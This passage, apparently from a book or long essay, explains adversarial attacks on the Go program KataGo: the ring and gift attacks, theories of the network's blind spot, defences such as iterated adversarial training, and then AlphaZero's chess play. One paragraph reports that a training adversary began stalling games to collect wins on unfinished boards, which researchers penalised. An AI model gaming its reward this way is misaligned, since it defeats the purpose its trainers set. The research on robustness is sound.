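He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his win against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

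Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won at each. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine stones would have a virtually 100% chance of beating any opponent, human or computer.

Pelrine needed only a general strategy to exploit the blind spot, and it still worked when the details of the game changed. If the adversary had relied on exact arrangements of stones that happened to confuse one network, a person could hardly have copied it.

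### Is KataGo superhuman?

The attack led to a dispute about what to call programs like KataGo. An explainer on the forum LessWrong was first titled *Go has been un-solved* (2023). After readers objected that "solved" has a technical meaning in game theory, the author renamed it *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The reasoning behind the new title is that a program can't be better than all humans if strong human players can beat it.

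Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the project, told Scientific American that the team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Wu's wording fits the evidence best because it separates average strength from worst-case strength. KataGo is far ahead of people in average strength, meaning its record against opponents who play ordinary good Go. Pelrine's wins show that in 2022 KataGo was not superhuman in worst-case strength, which is its record against whichever opponent does best against it.

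Even the claim about average strength is partly extrapolated. Wang and colleagues start from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and assume that ELF would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. They then link ELF to the newest KataGo network through games between programs. They estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points above the top human player.

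The calculation assumes that ratings are transitive, which is clearly untrue of the adversary. The assumption is more reasonable for the programs in the chain, since none of them trained to beat a particular opponent. The estimate also leaves a wide margin for error, so KataGo at thousands of visits would very probably still win.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a match without using the ring attack. He won two of three games in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls it the first official series a human has won against KataGo under these conditions.

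Two stones are worth about 18 points at the start. Shin chose this handicap because he thought that three stones would favour him and that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

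| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

In the first game, KataGo approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, but he lost the game in a battle along the lower side.

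The next game began with the Flying Dagger, the complicated joseki that KataGo had needed extra training on. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed more than 50 moves of it without an error, by which point a quarter of the board was settled. That left KataGo less space to catch up. In the final game, Shin played calmly for territory and was never in serious trouble.

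In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse after the match. Morse says the ring exploit was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won these games", and that its best-known form would no longer work because KataGo has trained on such positions, although researchers have found new attacks on versions of KataGo with defences.

Shin's result is still better than earlier games would suggest. Morse says that FineArt wins around 90% of its casual games against professionals who receive two stones. With a 10% chance in each game, Shin would have had less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. The conditions probably helped him. The FineArt games allow a minute per move, while Shin had hours, and Morse believes that KataGo's special mode for handicap games was turned off or reduced. That mode makes KataGo play more aggressively, as if its opponent searched less than KataGo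 does.

The match and Pelrine's games measure different things. Pelrine is much weaker than Shin, yet he gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won, because he steered the game into positions it misjudged. Shin played ordinary Go and needed a two-stone handicap. After winning the series, he said he was still not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with that handicap.

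## Why does KataGo misjudge a ring of stones?

KataGo loses to the ring attack because its network rates a doomed ring as safe. Its estimated chance of winning therefore often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swings wildly first, as it did between moves 248 and 272 of a game shown by Wang and colleagues, during a ko fight.

The four main possible explanations are that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, that its convolutional layers suit only small shapes, that self-play produces too few rings, and that deep learning in general is prone to such errors. More than one could be true.

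### Why more search only partly helps

A tree search confirms the danger only when it follows the right moves all the way to the capture. Until then it relies on the network, which rates the ring as safe at every step. The danger is therefore much harder to confirm in time when the capture comes many moves after KataGo's last chance to save the ring. If one visit in ten follows the right move at each step, a capture three moves away gets one visit in 1,000, and a capture eight moves away gets one in 100 million. Real searches shift their visits towards moves that turn out well, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the number of visits needed grows.

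The adversary's traps took an average of two more moves when KataGo searched with 10 million visits than when it searched less. Wang and colleagues measured 25 wins at each setting. If the true averages were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six of the traps against the smaller search took only three moves, while none against the larger search took fewer than five.

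Wang and colleagues then let KataGo search longer on the six short traps. With 500,000 visits it chose a correct move in five of them. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. Search can therefore make up for the network's error in many short traps, but even a billion visits failed in the five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move.

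### Counting the same liberties repeatedly

According to Wang and colleagues, David Wu suspects that information passes through the network much as a person would walk around the ring, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count each liberty several times and rate the ring as very safe.

KataGo could misjudge a ring of stones because a convolutional layer computes its result for each point from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty moves across the board one point per layer. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to move a running count along the stones in each direction, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. A stone's total is then its own liberties plus the counts arriving from both directions.

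This invented example uses a ring of 16 stones, numbered in order, with four liberties next to stones 1, 5, 9 and 13. The table gives the total at stone 3. In the last column, an opposing stone has replaced stone 16, which breaks the ring without removing a liberty.

| Layers | Closed ring | Broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 48 | 24 | 4 |

In the broken ring, the reports stop at the ends and the total settles at the correct number. In the closed ring, they keep circulating and add another eight liberties every 16 layers. The closed ring's total is briefly correct after eight layers, but the network cannot stop there because the count for the broken ring is still incomplete.

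Suppose the ring is racing against a white group with seven liberties. With only four liberties, the ring is losing the race and Black has to rescue it at once. But if the network counted eight, Black would seem to be ahead and free to play elsewhere, as KataGo does in its lost games. To avoid this error, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and it matters only when a large ring is on the board.

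KataGo's liberty markers cover groups with up to three liberties, so repeated counting should do the most harm while the ring has at least four. But the markers do not always prevent a blunder. Partway through its training, the adversary often won when KataGo, playing without search, filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected and then lost everything. The captured group in those games was more often not a ring, so repeated counting cannot explain all of KataGo's mistakes with large groups.

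### A local rule for large shapes

Convolution could also cause misjudgments without double counting. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports Wu's broader version of the idea, in which a convolutional network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and the rule fails on larger groups. This would explain KataGo's errors on large groups that were not rings.

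Ladders can also stretch across the whole board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks, which let every point on the board use information from every other point directly. The convolutional network recognised 59.15% of ladders correctly and the mixed one 80.01%, so convolution seems to make such patterns harder to learn.

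The cyclic-adversary built rings, and won, only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger, which hints that KataGo's error may depend on the size of the ring. Small rings are common in Go, since the stones around a one-point eye often form one, and no program could play well if it regularly misjudged them. But a small board also leaves less room to surround a ring from both sides and still hold enough territory to win, so the adversary's failure there does not show that KataGo judges smaller rings correctly.

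### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They prepared pairs of almost identical positions, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. In both positions, the same groups lived or died and the best next move was the same, and the score differed by at most a point. Yet many versions of KataGo gave very different evaluations to the two positions in each of the first two pairs in the table.

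Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Two channels stood out at layer 26. Wang and colleagues call them M4 and K15.

| Position | Change | State of the ring | Difference in the two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Swap the colours of neighbouring stones | Dead | Strong |
| From a person's game against KataGo | Change the colour of one stone | Dead | Strong |
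| Adapted from an adversary's game | Move one stone by one point | Alive | Visible but weaker |
| Same game, ring already broken | Move the latest stone | Broken in both positions | Nothing unusual |

The last row, a control, suggests that the two channels respond to whether the ring is closed, since moving a stone had no such effect when there was no closed ring. These pairs are also good evidence for part of Wu's hypothesis, because KataGo's evaluation changed when the ring closed even though the liberties stayed the same.

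The same two channels differed when Wang and colleagues compared KataGo with a later version trained on ring positions. Of the nine versions they examined without search, the two trained on rings differed most from the version the adversary had beaten. The difference was small up to about layer 11 and became pronounced around layers 16 to 22, so training on rings had mostly changed the later part of the network.

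These results narrow down where to look, but they do not show how the error arises. The activations began to diverge before layer 26, so Wang and colleagues warn that the two channels may not be the root cause. The channels also differ across the whole board, including points far from the ring, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. That pattern could come from a general judgment of who is winning, which would make it a result of the miscount.

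Researchers could test Wu's hypothesis directly by looking for a count inside the network that keeps growing as information goes round a ring, or by altering the two channels and checking whether KataGo then evaluates the ring correctly. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published either test. Ju and colleagues visualised which points their mixed network connects with each other, but such maps do not show how a network counts liberties.

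### Too few rings in the training games

Large rings are very uncommon in ordinary play, and self-play does not reliably correct errors about them because both sides share the same misjudgment. If a network has learned a simple rule for counting liberties, training would therefore do little to replace it. Rarity explains why the error survives, and Wu's hypothesis explains why the network overrates the ring instead of giving an uncertain evaluation.

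The adversary provides some evidence for this account. Its network is also convolutional and much smaller than KataGo's, but it trained on games that were full of rings. In its games against KataGo, its estimates of who would win changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. A small convolutional network can therefore avoid KataGo's extreme overconfidence if it has trained on enough of these positions. But the expert who studied the games suspected that the adversary sometimes misjudged rings too.

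Another rare pattern causes a similar error. In *ishinoshita*, a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures some of the opponent's stones in return. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group this way. An AlphaZero-type network gave one position in the problem a value of 0.99 for White, meaning an almost certain win. The paper suggests that the training data may contain too few examples of the pattern, but it does not test this by adding more.

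### A Go program without convolutions

To test whether convolution caused the error, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that relies on attention. In an attention layer, each point can take in information from anywhere on the board in a single step, so liberty counts don't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. If that were the only source of the error, this program should not have made it.

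The program, a transformer with 16 layers, trained for 563 GPU-days, entirely on games against itself. Training it on KataGo's games would have risked passing on KataGo's mistakes. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move.

The team's web page *Vision transformer* describes three games the program played against professionals, using 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang and then lost to Ryan Li, who gained an early advantage with the Flying Dagger joseki. Unlike KataGo, the program had no extra training for that joseki. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the joseki.

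The transformer was still vulnerable to rings. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic-adversary that had trained further against it. This version filled more of the board and tended to build smaller groups inside the ring. In one game, the transformer completed its ring on move 248 and captured the stones inside on move 255. The adversary then played back into the space they had left. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and it lost it on move 335.

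The original adversary plays like a novice and had trained only against KataGo, but it still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a ring attack of his own. These wins make it unlikely that the new adversary had found a weakness that only transformers have. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11.

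Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. Their transformer experiment shows that a program can have this blind spot without convolutions. Convolution may still contribute to KataGo's blind spot, since a transformer could learn a bad rule of its own. The transformer had also trained far less than the strongest KataGo networks, so some of its errors might disappear with more training.

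The comparison by Ju and colleagues suggests that the network's design affects how large the error is. They tested their two networks on 24 of the cyclic-adversary's games. The attack probability, as they call it, was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. The average squared error on ring positions was also lower for the mixed network, at 1.07 compared with 2.58. If they used AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, a network that rated every position as even would have an error of 1, slightly lower than the mixed network's.

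### Self-play or deep learning?

The transformer experiment changed the type of network, but the program was still a deep network trained by self-play, so its losses cannot show whether deep networks or self-play is responsible. Tseng and colleagues leave both possibilities open, although they call self-play a likely candidate. They suggest that a program that plays only itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

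Deep networks can have blind spots without self-play. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures, and they too fail on inputs chosen to mislead them. There is also weak evidence from Go. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model could recognise moves that leave an opposing group with exactly one liberty. In each of 1,000 pairs of positions, the same move did this in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. It was less accurate with larger groups, perhaps because it had trouble tracking their liberties. But a language model differs from KataGo in its input and training, so the two could easily fail for different reasons.

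The networks that Ju and colleagues tested on rings are more informative because both had learned to play on the full-sized board from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The convolutional network still had a high attack probability, so self-play is not necessary for this kind of error. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a network trained on either kind of game may have too few examples to correct a rule that works almost everywhere else.

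## Have the defences worked?

KataGo can learn to beat a particular ring attack by training on positions from it. But researchers have found a working attack on every defended version they have tested, usually by training an adversary to build a slightly different ring. The defences make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searches a lot, but they have not removed the blind spot.

### Training on ring positions

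In December 2022, David Wu began starting a few of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He had used the same method on the hardest problem in Go. Because the ring is already on the board, some of these games end with its capture, so the training data includes examples of such rings dying.

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as people playing online found other ring positions and the project added them. In total, 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that self-play seldom reaches. Most of these games serve other purposes, such as learning the Flying Dagger joseki.

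KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but the defence took several hundred million training steps to have much effect. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had undergone five months of ring training. The adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, compared with 97% against the undefended network.

Tseng and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the first attacks, then targeted the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much ring training as the May network. They trained the adversary from May for another 1,098 GPU-days, moving to newer KataGo networks as the project released them. The adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Since the adversary had also trained for longer, the rise from 47% to 65%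 doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

This adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had taught it to defend against many other versions of the attack, leaving fewer that work.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack, also learned this one, but needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that in his failed games, KataGo had responded to the danger at the last moment. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off and capture some stones attached to the ring, which would have been a valuable move even if he had not been attacking the ring. KataGo let him take them. It could still have saved the ring on its next move, but it played elsewhere.

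### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that wins without building a ring. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had settled on rings. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers two stones and cannot capture one in return because of the superko rule. This simplified example shows the bottom edge of a board. White (O) is KataGo, and the black group (X) has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live.

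```
1. Before     2. Gift       3. Capture    4. Recapture
X X X O O     X X X O O     X X X O O     X X X O O
X . O . O     X O O . O     X . . X O     X . O . O
```

White should connect its stones by playing in the gap on the right. Black could then not make an eye here, and its group would die. Instead, White adds a stone on the left, and Black captures two stones by playing in the gap. Capturing the stone Black just played would produce the fourth position, which is identical to the first, so superko forbids it. White has to play elsewhere, and Black connects, which leaves an eye on the left and saves the group.

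The attack depends on positional superko, the version of this rule that compares only the stones on the board. The ordinary ko rule would allow White's recapture, because the recapture does not return the board to the position immediately before Black's capture. Situational superko would also allow it, because that rule counts a position as repeated only if the same player is to move, and it was White's turn in the first position but would be Black's in the fourth.

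In one of the adversary's games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones on move 206, which did no harm. On move 344 it offered two more beside a large black group that had only one eye. The adversary, playing Black, captured them and made a second eye on move 347, which saved the group. KataGo was probably still ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

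KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the stones, so the marker appears too late unless the search looks ahead. In a comment on the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless. The developer's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

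This explains why KataGo evaluates the gift as safe, but not why it offers the gift at all, since the move would gain nothing even if White could recapture.

Search corrects this mistake more easily than a mistake about rings because it is only two or three moves deep. The adversary does much worse when KataGo uses more visits. Pelrine could copy the attack only against KataGo without search. At 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones.

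Partway through training, the adversary was prolonging ko fights so much that 59% of its games reached the limit of 900 moves. The training program scored these games on the unfinished board, and Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins only because the game was unfinished. They began to score games that reached the limit as losses, later added an extra penalty, and the stalling stopped.

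### The May 2024 network

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The defence worked faster than the first time. Against a network from May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger, more oblong rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It had trained only against KataGo with up to 1,024 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped, which they did because further training had become expensive.

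The new adversary also won 35% of games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that network. The December network was therefore weaker than the first test suggested.

The larger ring also seems easier for a person to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

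Wu's defence relies on people to find examples of each weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested a method that needs no knowledge of Go, called iterated adversarial training. They began with the undefended KataGo network from June 2022 and the original adversary, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. The victim plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary stops improving.
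2. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of the improved victim, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

The victim learns only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary produces half as much policy data as a game against itself. The 18% of games played against the adversary therefore supply about 10% of that data. In earlier trials, a share of 20% or more often weakened the victim's ordinary play, while a share of 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

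The victim learned each defence quickly. By the end of its training in each round, it won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It could also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents played poor Go.

The nine rounds of attack used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for the nine rounds of defence. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly when the victim used 16 visits or more. This was probably because they had got stuck on poor versions of the attack, not because the victim had become safe, since the ninth adversary could beat all the earlier victims as well as the latest one.

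The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The victim never trained against this adversary, and another round of training would probably have taught the victim to beat it. But the attacker would then have had another round of training too, and nothing in the first nine rounds indicates that it was running out of ring patterns to try.

All nine adversaries used rings and differed mostly in the group inside. The second built a very large inner group, the seventh and eighth used ko fights, and the ninth made a diamond of four stones. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the inner group has few liberties and the owner of the ring can usually capture it before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues think anyone who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

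### A fresh attacker

An adversary trained alongside the victim might not be a fair test, because each adapts to the other's play. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against the final victim, starting from the same early version as the gift adversary. It never played the victims from earlier rounds.

The new adversary still learned to build rings. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. At 256 visits, it won more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. Nine rounds of defence had therefore not increased the compute needed to attack the program at low visit counts.

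The new adversary gets KataGo to build part of its ring from bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. This shape is normally hard to cut, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner can play on the other. But when the ring is almost out of liberties, connecting fills one of its last liberties. The adversary threatens to cut a joint, KataGo connects, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the many black stones the adversary had left with a single liberty.

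A second new adversary passes on its first few turns and then builds a more conventional ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The team's web page *Iterated adversarial training* notes that KataGo, playing White, could win immediately by passing too, but a default setting prevents this. Changing that setting defeats this adversary, although the team thinks training with the other setting would have produced a different one.

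Neither result at 4,096 visits proves that the defence holds there. The ninth adversary beat the same victim at that setting, despite having trained only against 512 visits or fewer. The original adversary's late breakthrough against deep search also showed that progress in training is hard to predict.

### What improved

This table compares the attacks. The third column gives the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computing used to train its victim. The first attack's share is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's original training used more computing than Wang and colleagues estimated.

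| KataGo network | Adversary | Share of victim's computing | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
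| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Early passes | 9% | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |

With the defences, KataGo needs much less search to reduce its losses. The undefended network still lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits, whereas the defended networks lost between 27% and 56% at 65,536. The large ring's 56% implies a lower limit of only 0.12 on exploitability, and the ninth adversary's 42% implies no lower limit. But a superhuman program that loses 42% of its games to such a poor player still has a serious weakness.

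Tseng and colleagues tested the value of search more strictly by comparing how much extra visits improved KataGo's win rate against the adversaries with how much they improved it against a fixed version of itself. KataGo needed more visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the fixed version. Extra search worked well against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries.

They also define how much training an attack requires against a program with a fixed amount of search. It is the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games, say half, without using more computing per move than the program does. This can't exceed the computing used to train the program itself, because an attacker could repeat that training and expect to win half the games. Experiments can only lower this upper limit, since an attack that needs less computing to train may always exist.

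At 4,096 visits, the least compute used by any known attack that wins at least half its games was 2,223 GPU-days against the undefended network, 3,671 against the May 2024 network and 7,337 after nine rounds. But KataGo's own training compute also rose, so the attack on the May 2024 network still took only 9% of the compute used to train that network. An attacker who already has an older adversary needs even less. The large ring took 293 extra GPU-days, about 0.7% of the May 2024 network's training compute.

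The nine rounds also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended network won 66% of its games against the final defended network, although both were clearly superhuman.

### Why KataGo does not learn the general rule

A person who learns to capture the stones inside the ring can use the idea against any of these adversaries, but KataGo seems to learn each type of ring largely separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes this to the number of possible combinations. A ring can be large or small, with a large eye, a small one or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be in a capturing race with another group outside. Liberties and ko fights can also vary, and one ring can contain another.

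Races between ordinary large groups vary just as much, but they come up often in self-play. KataGo apparently applies too little of what it learns from them to rings. In the developer's view, each adversary finds one or two of the resulting weaknesses more or less by chance and gains nothing from finding the others. Training on that adversary's games then fixes the weaknesses it found but not the rest.

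If this account is right, more examples should help, but hand-written positions may never cover enough cases. Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful about adding examples. Because KataGo can learn to resist any fixed attack with little compute, they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully, though nobody knows how large that collection would have to be. Their third defence, replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, did not stop the ring attack either.

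### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. In May 2024, the project released the first of a larger, 28-block series of networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because running it would have required more engineering work on their modified version of KataGo. Their May 2024 target was the last and strongest network of the older 18-block design.

According to KataGo's training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games, and the run was still going in July 2026. The strongest network on the site then was a 40-block model released in April with help from the company ZhiziGo. The site calculates its ratings from about two million games between KataGo networks. It varies the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of these networks trained specifically to beat another. A higher rating is therefore weak evidence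 that a network would resist an adversary.

The project has also moved towards transformers. In May 2026, KataGo's release notes for version 1.16.5 announced experimental support for training transformers, but the playing program could not yet run them. By early August, the analysis service AI Sensei had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights, at essentially the same speed.

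Nobody appears to have published a test of the 28-block networks, the 2026 networks or the new transformers against cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason for caution, but that program had trained briefly and without KataGo's special starting positions. KataGo's new transformers could do better if they have learned from games that include rings. A proper test would train a new adversary against the current network.

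### Other ways to train

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computing, since that step used most of the computing in their nine rounds. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside the network directly, so nobody has to find a sequence of moves that causes the same failure. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack instead of freezing its weights.

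Other proposals replace ordinary self-play. One of them, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a population of players. In each round it calculates a mixture of them that is hard to exploit, trains a new player to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds that player to the population. Training a player to exploit the others can reward it for building rings, even if none of them would do so in ordinary play. The drawback is that every round requires training a new opponent, which was already the computationally demanding part of iterated adversarial training.

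Another approach is DeepNash, which DeepMind developed for the board game Stratego. It still learns by self-play, but a penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy keeps it from cycling through the same strategies. This penalty, together with staged updates to the reference, helps it approach a Nash equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues point out that the method has worked in a game whose tree of possible moves is 10^175 times larger than Go's.

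DeepNash may be less suited to the ring problem than that figure suggests. It deals mainly with cycling, whereas KataGo's error seems to persist because rings are rare in its games. More stable self-play would not necessarily produce more rings, but a population that includes players looking for weaknesses might. Tseng and colleagues did not test PSRO or DeepNash, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried either on full-sized Go.

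## Does chess show the same pattern?

Chess shows largely the same pattern as Go. AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people knew about chess, dropped some of their habits and still misjudged rare positions that people can understand. The errors are less serious in chess, however. The known failures of self-play chess programs concern single positions, whereas the ring attack beats KataGo in whole games that start from an empty board.

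### A rival that followed human rules

In Go, leaving out human knowledge mainly meant leaving out human games. Chess adds a different test, because AlphaZero's opponent, Stockfish 8, had not learned by imitating people. It judged positions by rules that programmers had written. As Silver and colleagues describe it, Stockfish turned a position *s* into a list of features φ, multiplied each by a weight *w* and added up the results:

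v(s) = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + φ₃w₃ + …

The features cover the pieces each side has, how freely they can move, pawn structure, king safety and much else. People chose the features and set the weights, partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. For example, a player who is a knight ahead might get 3 points and lose half a point for an exposed king, for a total of 2.5.

Human knowledge also guided Stockfish's search. Rules of thumb made it look further ahead after a check (a direct attack on the king) and helped it decide which captures to examine first. AlphaZero used none of these rules. It also had no book of opening moves and no table with the perfect move for every position with six pieces or fewer, both of which programs like Stockfish usually have.

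AlphaZero and Stockfish therefore differed in even more ways than AlphaGo Zero and Master did. AlphaZero used a neural network instead of Stockfish's formula, a different kind of search and different hardware. Its success shows that a chess program can do without human rules, but not that the rules were holding Stockfish back. Silver and colleagues think some of Stockfish's techniques would probably make AlphaZero stronger.

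### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero played 44 million training games against itself in nine hours and was outperforming Stockfish after about four. In the 2017 match, each program had one minute per move:

| AlphaZero's colour | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Black | 3 | 47 | 0 |

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Strong chess programs draw so often that even a clear difference in skill produces a modest gap in rating, so this result looks far less one-sided than AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee.

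Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the match conditions. Stockfish normally spends more time on some moves than others, which a fixed minute per move prevented. It ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. The version used was also a year old.

DeepMind answered most of these objections in the final version of the AlphaZero paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes for stored positions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points, half the earlier figure. Longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws, so the drop doesn't measure how much the earlier conditions had hurt Stockfish. The hardware still couldn't be equalised,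 because AlphaZero ran on TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

### Which openings AlphaZero chose

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. In 1.e4, for example, White opens by moving the pawn in front of the king to e4.

Silver and colleagues examined the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played each frequently during training. It also beat Stockfish convincingly in matches that started from these openings, so it had not simply learned to avoid openings it played badly.

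McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked the network's move probabilities through new training runs of a million steps. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probabilities. Within about 10,000 more steps, it came to favor 1.e4. By step 60,000, it gave 80% of its probability to four of the 20 possible replies to 1.e4, all four standard in human play.

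To compare this with human history, McGrath and colleagues measured how varied the first moves were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of each first move. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to choosing among 2^H equally common moves.

| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, end of three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 7 to 8 |
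| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with every option and narrowed them down, while people started almost exclusively with 1.e4 and took centuries to add alternatives. These opposite trends are clear even though both figures are imperfect. The early human figure comes from only 135 recorded games, and AlphaZero's final figure somewhat overstates the variety of moves it prefers, because random noise in its training games keeps some probability on weak moves.

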